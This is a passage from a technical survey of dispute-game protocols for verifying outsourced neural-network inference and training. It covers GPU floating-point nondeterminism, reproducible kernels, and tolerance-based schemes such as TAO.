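Conway and colleagues keep the virtual machine in opML but use it as little as possible. They compile the same model twice, once for ordinary processors and graphics processors and once for the MIPS machine. If a dispute arises, the parties first run the computation at close to normal speed to find the disputed part. They then compile only that part for the virtual machine, load only the data it needs, and bisect down to one MIPS instruction that the contract can execute. This gets around the 4.3-gigabyte limit, and Conway and colleagues report that a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor can handle the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

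The two compiled versions must give identical results. Conway and colleagues achieve this partly with *fixed-point* numbers, which a computer stores and adds as whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't matter. For the rest, they use a software library that performs floating-point arithmetic the same way on every machine. They expect fixed-point numbers to reduce accuracy only minimally, but customers still get a converted model, a drawback Song also sees in cryptographic proofs. Allen and colleagues add that the MIPS machine can't run operations in parallel and still has to update its memory tree at every write, so a large disputed matrix multiplication remains slow.

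A different limitation of Agatha and Verde is that the parties must know the graph before the run. This is not a problem for an image classifier, but a chatbot's reply ends whenever the model outputs a stop token, so the number of passes through the network depends on earlier results. Allen and colleagues criticize Agatha for requiring someone to lay out every possible path in advance.

Arbigraph, by Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025), is meant to remove this restriction. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the parties first commit to a *symbolic graph*, which represents the computation, including its branches and loops. Each party then builds an *execution graph* of what happened in its own run and commits to the result. The design can express any program, supports parallel execution, and accesses memory in constant time regardless of memory size. In Mirkin and colleagues' experiments with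 language models and matrix multiplication, the speedup from parallel execution grew in proportion to matrix size. They also ran the protocol on the Avalanche blockchain to measure its cost.

| | Unit of dispute | What the referee must run |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | One operator, or a smaller piece of it | That operator, with exactly the same arithmetic as the providers |
| Anchuri and colleagues | One neuron | A weighted sum and a simple function |
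| Agatha | One basic operation, such as an addition | That operation, emulated in a contract |
| opML | One MIPS instruction | That instruction, in a contract |
| Arbigraph | Part of an execution graph | A check small enough for a contract |

A larger unit makes the protocol simpler, because the providers don't have to break their fast code down into tiny steps that reproduce it exactly. But the referee then needs more computing power, which is why Allen and colleagues consider Verde unsuitable for smart contracts. Arun and colleagues leave a contract version for future work, and in a summary for Gensyn, the company developing Verde, they also mention a jury of verifiers as a possible referee. A client with a laptop can run most single operators, so the choice of unit matters mainly when the referee is a blockchain.

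## Making honest runs agree bit for bit

Verde's referee computes the disputed operator itself and compares hashes, so it rules against an honest provider whose result is off by a single bit. Honest runs on ordinary software differ by much more than that. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a language model's responses can change significantly with the batch size or the number or version of graphics processors. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that such changes moved the accuracy of one seven-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points and the length of its answers by thousands of tokens.

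### What changes the order of addition

A *kernel* is a program that runs on a graphics processor, usually to carry out one operator. To add a long list of numbers, a kernel divides it among many threads. Each thread adds its own share, groups of threads combine their subtotals, and the groups then combine theirs. Yang and colleagues describe this as a tree of additions. Two kernels that use the same tree and round in the same way produce the same bits. The tree depends on the number of threads and how many numbers each one adds.

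In a matrix multiplication, each element of the result is a separate sum. If the result has only a few elements, a kernel may split each sum into several parts and compute them in parallel, a technique called *split-K*. cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, chooses a kernel based on the matrices' dimensions, using rules that Nvidia doesn't publish.

One of those dimensions depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a provider processes together. A customer's answer can so depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason language model services give different answers to the same prompt, even when token selection involves no randomness.

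The result also depends on the chip. Most of a network's arithmetic runs on *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in a single instruction, in an order software can't change. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out this order in *Hawkeye* by feeding in specially chosen numbers. An A100 adds the running total to the first eight products, then adds the other eight. The newer H100 adds the running total and all 16 products together. Both chips line the numbers up with the largest one and cut off any digits that don't fit; the A100 keeps 24 binary digits and the H100 keeps 25.

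Suppose the running total is 0, the first two products are 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, the ninth is 0.25, and the rest are 0. On the A100, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.25 is added, so the result is 0.25. On the H100, the 0.25 is too small to keep next to 16,777,216, so the result is 0.

Some differences come from operations other than addition. Graphics processors have special circuits for exponentials and square roots, and IEEE 754 doesn't fix the results of functions such as exponentials. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that Nvidia's circuits were off by up to two units in the last digit, but always by the same amount for the same input.

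All of this is deterministic, so the same configuration gives the same bits every time. With *atomic additions*, however, each thread adds its subtotal to a shared memory location as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on memory delays and even on the chip's temperature. Two runs on the same machine can then give different results.

Atomic additions are rare in inference. Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines' finding that a pass through a language model usually contains none. In Cankaya's tests, the only truly random results came from kernels that unpack compressed weights. Switching to another kernel eliminated the randomness for one model with compressed weights, Qwen3-8B. Atomic additions are more of a problem in training, because some widely used kernels for the backward pass contain them.

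Cankaya ran the same inputs under many conditions and compared the results:

| Difference between two runs | Same bits? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, unless a kernel uses atomic additions |
| Another card of the same model | Yes |
| H100 instead of H200 | Yes |
| A100 instead of A40, L40S or H100 | No |
| Layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 processors | Yes |
| Nvidia's CUDA software, version 12.8 or 12.9 (on an A100) | Yes |
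| CUDA 11.8 or 12.1 | No, internal values differ by 1–5% |
| Number of other requests in the batch | Usually not |
| Text of the other requests | Yes |

The A40 and the A100 belong to the same Nvidia generation, so choosing chips by generation isn't enough to make runs agree bit for bit. Batch size stopped making a difference when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

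### Fixing the order with RepOps

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps (Reproducible Operators), which performs floating-point operations in the same order on every supported machine. This is how it multiplies an M × K matrix A by a K × N matrix B:

```
for i = 0 to M-1:          # any order
  for j = 0 to N-1:        # any order
    sum = 0
    for k = 0 to K-1:      # fixed order
      sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
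    C[i][j] = sum
```

Only the inner loop, which adds up the products for one element of the result, has to run in sequence. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exp, sin and tanh.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch on Nvidia chips. An overhead of 100% means that the job takes twice as long:

| Chip | Model | Inference overhead | Training overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
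| A100 (40 GB) | Llama-1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100 (40 GB) | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 84% | 312% |
| T4 (16 GB) | Llama-1B | 218% | 374% |
| T4 (16 GB) | DistilBERT | 74% | 258% |
| A100 (80 GB) | Llama-8B | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning) |

DistilBERT does badly in training partly because its small matrices have too few elements to keep the processor busy when each sum has to run in sequence. It also uses several operators that Arun and colleagues hadn't optimized.

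These figures probably understate the slowdown for a typical provider. Both sides of the comparison used 32-bit numbers, while large models mostly run on 16-bit numbers and tensor cores. Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as ordinary cores for some calculations. RepOps can't simply switch to tensor cores, because their built-in order of operations differs from chip to chip.

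However, a fixed order doesn't have to be sequential. Adding 4,096 products one by one takes 4,096 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes 12 rounds. Yang and colleagues built this balanced order into the compiler for Triton, a common language for writing kernels. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of the speed of versions that could add in any order. So some of RepOps' overhead may come from the particular order it uses.

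### Gensyn's product

Gensyn has since built RepOps into the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which anyone can download. A user picks a model and a prompt, and REE returns the model's text and a *receipt* containing hashes of the model version, settings, prompt and output. Someone else can then run REE's `verify` command, which repeats the whole job on their machine and checks whether the output matches.

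Gensyn's documentation lists version 0.8.0 as the current release of REE, which handles inference but not training. It runs models of up to 72 billion parameters, spreading the layers over several processors if necessary, and also works on Apple's chips. The documentation describes the reproducible mode as slightly slower than the ordinary ones.

REE produces the bit-identical results that Verde needs, but its `verify` command doesn't play a dispute game, so it can't show a weak referee which of two conflicting outputs is right. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville suggest using it for benchmarks, outsourced inference and settling markets, but mention no real dispute that it has helped settle. Gensyn has archived its test network products, including RL Swarm, which trained models across many people's computers, and says no official swarms are running.

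Updates can also invalidate old receipts. Version 0.6.0 changed the bits that one normalization kernel produces, 0.7.0 changed how some models split text into tokens, and 0.8.0 changed part of the attention calculation for contexts longer than 256 tokens. An honest provider running the wrong version could therefore lose a dispute, so the client has to specify the exact version in advance.

Some of REE's components are proprietary, and users download them from Gensyn's servers. A bug or a backdoor in one of them could make all the providers compute the same wrong answer.

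### Logging doubtful roundings

Another approach lets machines add in different orders and then rounds away the differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, train with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Adding in a different order mostly changes the last few of a 64-bit number's 53 significant binary digits, and rounding to 32 bits keeps only 24.

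The exceptions are values that fall almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose, for example, that the parties round to whole numbers. The provider gets 7.4999 and rounds down to 7, while the challenger gets 7.5001 and rounds up to 8. From then on their runs diverge. To prevent this, the provider logs that it rounded down, and the challenger follows the log and rounds down too.

But the challenger can't always copy the provider's rounding direction. If the provider gets 6.9999 and the challenger gets 7.0001, both should round to 7, but a challenger who rounded up like the provider would get 8. So the provider logs a direction only when its value is further than some threshold from the number it rounds to. Otherwise it logs "ignore", and the challenger rounds normally. When rounding to whole numbers, a threshold of 0.25 works as long as the two parties' values always differ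 by less than 0.25.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They used three different Nvidia chips, and every pairing produced identical models. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the challenger.

Even with five entries packed into each byte, the log took up 18 to 22 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 91 to 105 megabytes for ResNet-50. In an average GPT-2 step, the challenger needed the log to correct only about 21 of roughly 92 million roundings, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones will need correcting.

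The steps were also very small, at 512 tokens each for GPT-2, so the log came to at least 35 kilobytes per token. Large language models often train on a million tokens or more per step. At the same rate, each million-token step would produce a log of about 35 gigabytes, and a larger model would need more per token.

Arun and colleagues object to the size of the log and to the assumption, which nothing guarantees, that errors always stay within the extra digits. (They say the GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, but it had 117 million, so the log is even larger relative to the model than they suggest.) They also point out that the method needs higher precision than the model's own, while developers want to train in lower precision to save time and memory.

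A dishonest provider could also try to exploit the log. If it knows which chip the challenger has, it can look for values near the halfway point and choose which way to round each one. With n such values, it can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models, all of which would pass. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the provider little power, because there are few such values and all the models still come from the correct data and settings.

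That argument depends on the challenger following the log only for values near the halfway point. The correction rule in the paper's main text doesn't check this. If the challenger gets 7.9 and the log records "down", the rule gives 7. The challenger should therefore confirm that its value is near the halfway point before following the log.

### Recording the configuration and replaying it

Since most differences are deterministic, a provider can also run its usual software at full speed and record what someone else would need to get the same bits. Cankaya lists five items:

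1. the exact model of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the provider used
3. how the provider divided the model among its processors, both for reading the prompt and for generating the answer
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each pass through the model

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The fifth adds one integer per pass, or slightly more if the provider mixes new prompts and half-finished answers in the same batch. This works only if no kernel uses atomic additions.

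A challenger with the same type of chip can then repeat the run. Only the number and length of the other customers' requests affect the result, so the challenger doesn't need to see them and can fill the batch with meaningless text instead.

A party with different hardware can emulate the chip. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding that the graphics processor makes. It adds numbers in the same order as the tensor cores and cuts off digits the same way. For the special circuits, Cankaya tried every possible input and stored the results. The table for exponentials alone takes 4 gigabytes. The emulator also has to copy a choice by Nvidia's compiler to merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

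The emulator matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared for a Qwen3-4B attention block on an A100, at a length of 4,000 tokens. It also matched the model's other main type of block on four kinds of Nvidia chip. On an A100, it matched passes through all 36 layers for prompts of 32 and 250 tokens.

Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, but it reproduced 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices bit for bit. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) provides similar models of four generations of data-centre chips. Cankaya used these models in building the emulator.

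Nvidia's closed software is harder to emulate than its chips. On an H100 with a 100-token text, cuBLAS selected a kernel that Cankaya couldn't model, and 37.9% of the numbers from one matrix multiplication came out different. The problem disappeared for longer texts.

Yang and colleagues may have found a way around it. To learn where cuBLAS splits a sum of 576 products into parts, they set every product to zero except a tiny number at the start and a neighbouring pair, 1,024 and −1,024, which they moved along the row. While the pair was in the same part as the tiny number, adding 1,024 erased the tiny number and the result was zero. Once the pair reached position 192, it cancelled out in a separate part and the tiny number remained, so the first part had 192 products. With tests like this, they wrote kernels that match cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, except in cases affected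 by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

Emulation is much slower than running the model normally, but in a dispute game the referee would need to emulate only the disputed operator. Two honest providers that choose their own configurations can still disagree from the first operator onwards, so replay suits a system in which one provider posts a result with its configuration and challengers use that same configuration. A challenger without the right chip would have to emulate the entire run, which is realistic for a short answer but not for training.

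### Kernels that ignore the batch

*Batch-invariant* kernels remove the fifth item from Cankaya's list. *CoRun* (2026) defines them as kernels that give a request the same output regardless of its position in the batch or which other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines released a set of them in 2025, and the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's adoption.

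The first versions were slow. In one of Thinking Machines' tests, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for reproducible output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels.

Newer methods slow computation much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but always gives them a batch of the same shape, which adds 5.4 to 6.9% to the running time, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubles the running time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that mismatches come from switching between them. They fixed the few values that control the switching, which limited the slowdown to 4–17%.

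Companies have their own reasons to want bit-for-bit agreement. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them. If the two compute slightly different probabilities, training can become unstable. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, a training run with ordinary kernels collapsed, while a run in which the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit stayed stable. DeepSeek built its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models on batch-invariant kernels and reports minimal overhead. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and dropped split-K wherever it could. A provider that already uses such kernels would need little extra work to support a dispute game.

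Even with batch-invariant kernels, the providers need the same type of chip as well as the same software to get identical results, because an A100 and an H100 add in different orders inside their tensor cores.

### Large training runs, low precision and other chips

Large training runs use many processors, which have to add up their results after every step. The order of those additions depends on the number of processors and how the developer divides the work among them. Arun and colleagues' version of RepOps worked on one processor at a time, and they left larger setups for future work. REE can use several processors, but only by giving each one different layers, so no sum is spread across them. *CoRun* describes kernels that use the same tree of additions within and between processors, so the result stays the same when a provider splits individual operators among more processors.

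DeepSeek has gone furthest with training, using software that is deterministic from end to end. Yang and colleagues explain that where other developers use atomic additions in the backward pass, DeepSeek gives each part of the chip its own storage and adds up the contents in a fixed order. A second provider with the same software and an identical cluster could presumably repeat a run. But DeepSeek built this for debugging and stability, and matching an outside party's run would be a harder test.

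Reproducibility at low precision is also only partly solved. REE now supports 16-bit numbers, but its reproducible mode for more heavily compressed models is experimental and needs an H100. Yang and colleagues found that two tensor-core instructions on Nvidia's GB300 gave the same bits for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit ones. Emulating an 8-bit model therefore requires knowing which instruction each kernel uses.

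Most of this work covers only Nvidia's chips. Researchers have modelled the matrix circuits in some AMD chips, and Cankaya expects the emulator's approach to work for them too, but hasn't tested it. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that checks whether two AMD kernels will give the same bits, which helps make AMD chips agree with one another but not with Nvidia's. REE matches more operators on Apple's chips with each release.

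For now, a dispute game over a large training run would probably require all providers to use the same chips and software. This weakens the one-honest assumption, because a design flaw in the chip or a bug in the software would give them all the same wrong result.

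## Disputes that tolerate rounding differences

Providers with different chips can take part in a dispute game without giving up their usual fast kernels for reproducible ones if the referee accepts small differences as rounding. The referee then checks whether two states are close instead of identical. This leaves gaps in the proof that an honest provider always wins, because the proof relies on exact equality in several places. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a dispute game for neural networks that closes most of these gaps, though it brings back a majority vote for close cases.

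### Why bisection needs exact equality

Two numbers that are each close to a third may not be close to each other, so closeness, unlike equality, is not *transitive*. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 1.00 is close to 1.04 and 1.04 is close to 1.08, but 1.00 and 1.08 are too far apart.

An exact search ends at a step where both parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it, so at least one of them made a false claim. If the search tolerates small differences, the parties may agree only roughly on the state before the step. Suppose A holds 1.00, B holds 1.04, and the tolerance treats these as equal. The next step multiplies by 10, and both parties compute it correctly, but their results of 10.0 and 10.4 differ by more than the tolerance. The search stops at this step, and a referee who recomputes it from A's value rules against B, even though neither party made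 a mistake.

Honest challengers may point to different steps because their chips round differently. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and a provider reports 1.000 after some layer. A challenger whose chip gives 1.049 accepts that value and looks for the error in later layers, while one whose chip gives 1.051 rejects it and looks in that layer or earlier ones.

The most serious problem is that accepted errors might add up. In an exact game, a provider with a wrong final answer must have made a false claim about at least one step. With a tolerance of τ, it can be off by almost τ at every step without failing a single check. If each step magnifies existing differences by a factor of up to g, the error after n steps can reach

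τ(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

For 100 steps, this is 100τ if g = 1, but about 138,000τ if g = 1.1.

Hashes can't show whether two numbers are close. The provider can still use hashes as commitments, but the challenger has to obtain the provider's tensors and compare the numbers directly.

### From the whole model to one operator

TAO is meant for models that a challenger can rerun, such as language models with public weights. A coordinator records the commitments and enforces the deadlines. The prototype's coordinator is a contract on an Ethereum test network, but Yao and colleagues say a trusted central service would also work.

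Before anyone uses the model, its owner commits to three things:

- the weights, through a Merkle root over all the weight tensors
- the computational graph, through a second root over each operator's type, settings and inputs
- a set of thresholds for each operator, which nobody can change during a dispute

Yao and colleagues set the thresholds from measurements. They ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of Nvidia graphics processor (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100), and compared every operator's output between each pair of processors. Because an output's size can vary with the input, they recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum, instead of setting a limit for each element. To get the threshold for each percentile, they took its highest value across all pairs and inputs and tripled it as a safety margin.

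To answer a request, the provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers the two roots, the input, the output, and details such as the chip and software versions. If nobody objects in time, the result becomes final. A challenger who reruns the model and finds a difference above the thresholds can open a dispute:

1. The provider splits the disputed operators, in their fixed order, into N groups. For each group, it sends hashes of the tensors that enter and leave it, and Merkle proofs that the operators and weights belong to the committed model.
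2. The challenger runs the groups, compares its results with the provider's, and picks the first group whose output breaks a threshold.
3. By picking this group, the challenger accepts all the earlier groups. It also accepts the provider's committed tensors as the inputs to this one.
4. The parties repeat this with the chosen group until one operator remains.

To see whether an output breaks a threshold, the challenger divides each observed percentile by the permitted one. Suppose it finds the following for one operator:

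| Share of elements | Permitted difference | Observed difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 |
| 99% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
| 100% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |

The highest ratio is above 1, so the operator's group fails. The full rule uses 22 percentiles of both the absolute and the relative differences. It therefore detects a provider that makes a large change to a few elements or a small change to nearly all of them.

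The third instruction solves the problem with the step that multiplies by 10. B must start from A's committed value of 1.00, so it gets 10.0, as A did. Once the search has reached a single operator, both parties have exactly the same inputs, so any remaining difference comes from that operator alone.

The same numbers always lead to the same choice of group, but two challengers with different chips get slightly different numbers and could choose different groups if a result lies close to a threshold. The safety margin makes this unlikely for an honest provider's results. A dishonest provider can aim for results just below the threshold, where the challenger's chip may determine whether the search finds anything.

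Once the dispute has narrowed to a single operator, the challenger recomputes its output and checks whether any element of the provider's output differs by more than a theoretical limit on rounding error. If one does, the challenger can demand a proof that the output is within the limit, and the provider loses if it can't supply one. If the output is within the theoretical limit but exceeds the measured thresholds, the dispute goes to a committee. Each member reruns the operator on the committed inputs and votes on whether the provider's output is within the thresholds.

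### How large an honest rounding error can be

The theoretical limit comes in two versions, and a long sum shows how they differ. When a computer rounds a result to a 32-bit floating-point number, the relative error is at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding n numbers x₁, …, xₙ one after another takes n − 1 additions, and each addition rounds the running total. Apart from the tiny effect of earlier roundings, the running total is never larger than

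T = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|

so each addition contributes an error of at most uT. In the worst case, all these errors are as large as possible and point the same way, which gives a total of (n − 1)uT. The exact formula also covers the effect of earlier roundings on later ones:

worst-case error = γₙ₋₁T, where γₖ = ku/(1 − ku)

For a sum of 4,096 terms, γ₄₀₉₅ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If the absolute values of the terms add up to 1,000, an honest result could be off by as much as 0.24.

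In practice some of the errors are positive and some are negative, so they largely cancel. The second version of the limit treats them as independent random numbers that average zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then says that n − 1 errors of at most uT each add up to more than

λ√(n − 1) · uT

with probability at most 2e^(−λ²/2), for any λ we choose. TAO uses λ = 4. For 4,096 terms, this gives a limit of 4 × √4,095 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times tighter than the worst case. The chance that an honest sum exceeds it is at most 2e⁻⁸, or 0.067%. This is where TAO's confidence level of 99.93% comes from.

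TAO's formula goes back to Higham and Mary's *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (2019). They apply the 99.93% to the chain of roundings that affects one term of the sum. To cover all 4,096 terms, they add up the failure probabilities, but 4,096 × 0.067% is more than 100%, so their theorem guarantees nothing at λ = 4. In *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019), Ipsen and Zhou avoid this addition by applying an inequality like Hoeffding's to the total error of the sum, so the 99.93% is reasonable for one sum.

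But a matrix multiplication produces one such sum for every element of its output, and TAO's check fails the provider if even one element is outside the limit. In a tensor with a million elements, a failure rate of 0.067% would put about 670 honest elements outside. To be 99.93% sure that all of them are inside, each element's failure probability has to be a million times smaller:

2e^(−λ²/2) = 2e⁻⁸/1,000,000, so λ = √(2 × (8 + ln 1,000,000)) ≈ 6.6

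The limit for a sum of 4,096 terms then rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. TAO could easily accommodate this small increase.

It may not be necessary, because the formula greatly overstates the risk. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 sums of products of random numbers between 0 and 1, and even the limit for λ = 1 held in all but one case. They also tested more than 900 systems of equations from real applications, and λ = 2.26 was enough for every one.

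But the assumption that errors are random fails in some cases. Higham and Mary added up 100 million products, none of them negative. After about a million, the running total was so large that many of the remaining terms were too small to change it. Rounding then mostly lowered the total, and the total error outgrew the limit for any fixed λ. With 16-bit numbers, this starts at around 10,000 terms. If all the terms are identical, the same rounding error repeats many times in a row instead of cancelling. Tensor cores also push the errors to one side, because they cut off digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

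The check itself has a smaller gap. Both limits measure distance from the exact result, so two honest results on opposite sides of it can differ by up to twice the limit. TAO compares the provider's output with a reference computed in 32-bit arithmetic and allows a difference of only one limit. This probably makes no difference in practice, because Yao and colleagues tested two transformer models and measured differences between chips that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

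Some operators have several stages. Softmax, for example, subtracts the largest score from every score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides each one by the total. For these operators, TAO calculates how much each stage magnifies the errors from the one before, then adds the new rounding error. It doesn't carry errors from one operator to the next, because after thousands of operators the error limits would be too wide to be useful.

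### How well the checks resisted cheating

Yao and colleagues tested TAO against a simulated dishonest provider on the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large and the language model Qwen3-8B. The provider knew the weights, the thresholds and the rules of the dispute game. It could change the results of intermediate operators up to the limit each check allowed, and it tried to turn the model's prediction into a particular wrong class or next token. Each input had five targets, with scores ranging from close to the original prediction's to far below it. The team made 1,250 attempts per model against the measured thresholds and 2,500 against each theoretical limit.

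The table shows how often the provider succeeded. Where the rate depended on the target, it gives the lowest and highest values:

| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic limit | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The worst-case limit is too loose for language models. Even the probabilistic limit allowed some attempts to change the model's prediction to succeed on Qwen3-8B, and some still succeeded when the limit was halved. The measured thresholds blocked every attempt, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. The failed attempts closed at most 12% of the score gap between the original prediction and the target.

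The provider could alter many operators at once, so these tests directly address the worry that accepted errors add up. Yao and colleagues also found that differences between chips stayed roughly level from the first operator to the last, apart from a few spikes. In terms of the earlier formula, real networks don't seem to magnify small differences at every step. But this evidence comes from three models and one kind of attack, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

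With the measured thresholds, 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms. A sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 unjustified disputes a day for a service with a million daily requests. Yao and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for the theoretical limits, so their tests don't show whether λ = 4 is enough for large tensors.

The calibration also relies on only 50 inputs. Yao and colleagues argue that this is enough because their estimates for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles had stabilized, but false alarms are more likely to come from the extremes, which depend on rare inputs. New chips and software can also cause false alarms. In Cankaya's tests, some versions of Nvidia's CUDA software shifted a model's internal values by far more than TAO's thresholds probably allow. Yao and colleagues suggest keeping a list of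 approved configurations and recalibrating whenever it grows.

All the tests used 32-bit arithmetic with the tensor cores' faster, less precise mode switched off. Yao and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 0.3% on Qwen3-8B, but this covers only a few settings that make the software more predictable. It excludes the much larger overhead of 32-bit arithmetic for a provider that would normally use 16-bit numbers. In principle, TAO can handle a 16-bit model if the owner commits to that format and calibrates it separately. But a rounding error in the common 16-bit format can be 8,192 times as large as in the 32-bit one, so the thresholds would have to be wider, giving a provider more room to cheat. It is unknown whether the success rate of cheating would still be zero.

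### Long answers and training runs

The test on Qwen3-8B covered only one next token. In a 1,000-token answer, a dishonest provider has 1,000 opportunities to change a token, and one changed token can change everything after it. At some positions, two candidate tokens will have almost the same score, so a difference within the tolerance is enough to change which one is chosen.

When two tokens have nearly equal scores, an honest provider is not at risk, because it has committed to its scores. Those scores determine one correct token, and the challenger has to continue from it. But a dishonest provider can shift the scores slightly before committing, and so pick whichever token it prefers. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near-ties, such as taking the first token in alphabetical order or using a hash of public data to choose.

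Such a rule must define a near-tie, which brings back the original problem. If scores within 0.1 of each other count as tied, one honest machine may find a gap of 0.0999 and apply the rule, while another finds 0.1001 and takes the token with the higher score. A provider can therefore still influence the choice when the gap is close to the threshold, but if the rule uses a hash, the provider at least can't decide which token the rule would pick.

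For training, Yao and colleagues suggest searching first for the training step where the runs diverge and then for the operator within that step, as Verde does, but they haven't tested this. Two honest training runs on different chips can drift further apart with every step, until their weights differ by more than any sensible tolerance. A challenger that compared its own run with the provider's would then open disputes against honest providers and lose them. It would have to restart from the provider's saved states and check each stretch of training separately, so that the drift can't build up.

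### What a dispute costs, and who decides it

Yao and colleagues measured complete disputes for the same three models and for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. The graphs have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. With two groups per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once, which is close to the single run that repeated halving should take. The amount varies because some groups contain operators that need much more computation than those in other groups.

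A dispute used about 2 million gas, slightly more than the 1.8 million that Agatha uses to narrow a dispute to a single addition. Each extra round added about 89,000 gas. An undisputed result used about 226,000. For BERT-large, splitting the operators into 12 groups per round reduced the search from 11 rounds to about three, and Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 groups.

These drawbacks are modest. A more important one is that the committee must have an honest majority. In an exact dispute game, an honest provider wins even if everyone else is dishonest. Under TAO, a challenger can take an honest provider to the committee, and a dishonest majority can rule against it. A dishonest majority can also clear a provider that cheated.

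The chance of this depends on the committee's size and the candidates the coordinator draws from. If 30% of the candidates are dishonest and work together, a randomly drawn committee of 11 has a dishonest majority 7.8% of the time. For a committee of 51, this falls to about 0.14%. A large committee is practical because each member runs only one operator. But random selection doesn't help if most of the candidates belong to the same company, or if they all rely on the same faulty software.

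The committee is also needed only for deviations that are too large for the measured thresholds but small enough to pass as rounding in theory. In the tests, a provider with this much freedom could change a chosen prediction of Qwen3-8B in at most 2.4% of attempts. This would be tolerable for many customers, apart from the problem with long answers. According to Yao and colleagues, a provider that swaps the model for a smaller one or secretly compresses it usually ends up far outside the theoretical limits. The coordinator can convict such a provider from the proof alone, so one honest challenger is enough.

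TAO needs the committee because a smart contract can't run a matrix multiplication. A client with its own computer could act as the referee, as in Verde, and apply the measured thresholds. This would restore the one-honest assumption, provided the calibration included the client's type of machine. Disputes on a blockchain require a vote, a looser check, or providers whose results match bit for bit.

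### Proofs in approximate arithmetic

Yao and colleagues have experimental evidence that accepted errors stay harmless. Cryptographers have recently proved limits on such errors in a different setting, where a referee checks a single provider by asking it questions.

This approach starts from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's single-prover protocol for circuits. The referee reduces the prover's claim about one layer to a claim about the next, until the claim is about the input, which the referee can check itself. At each stage the referee compares polynomials at a random point. With exact arithmetic, a false claim about one layer almost always leads to a false claim about the next.

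With rounding, the referee has to accept values that nearly match. Two different polynomials can nearly match at many more points than they match exactly, so a dishonest provider may be able to start with a large error and shrink it a little each round until it is small enough to pass. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues showed how to limit this for the part of the protocol that checks a single large sum, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025). Das, Gupta and colleagues then extended the method to whole circuits in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

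Das and colleagues use two error limits, a small one called Δ₀ and a larger one called Δ. For a claimed output y and an exact output C(x), the protocol guarantees the following:

- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the referee always accepts an honest provider.
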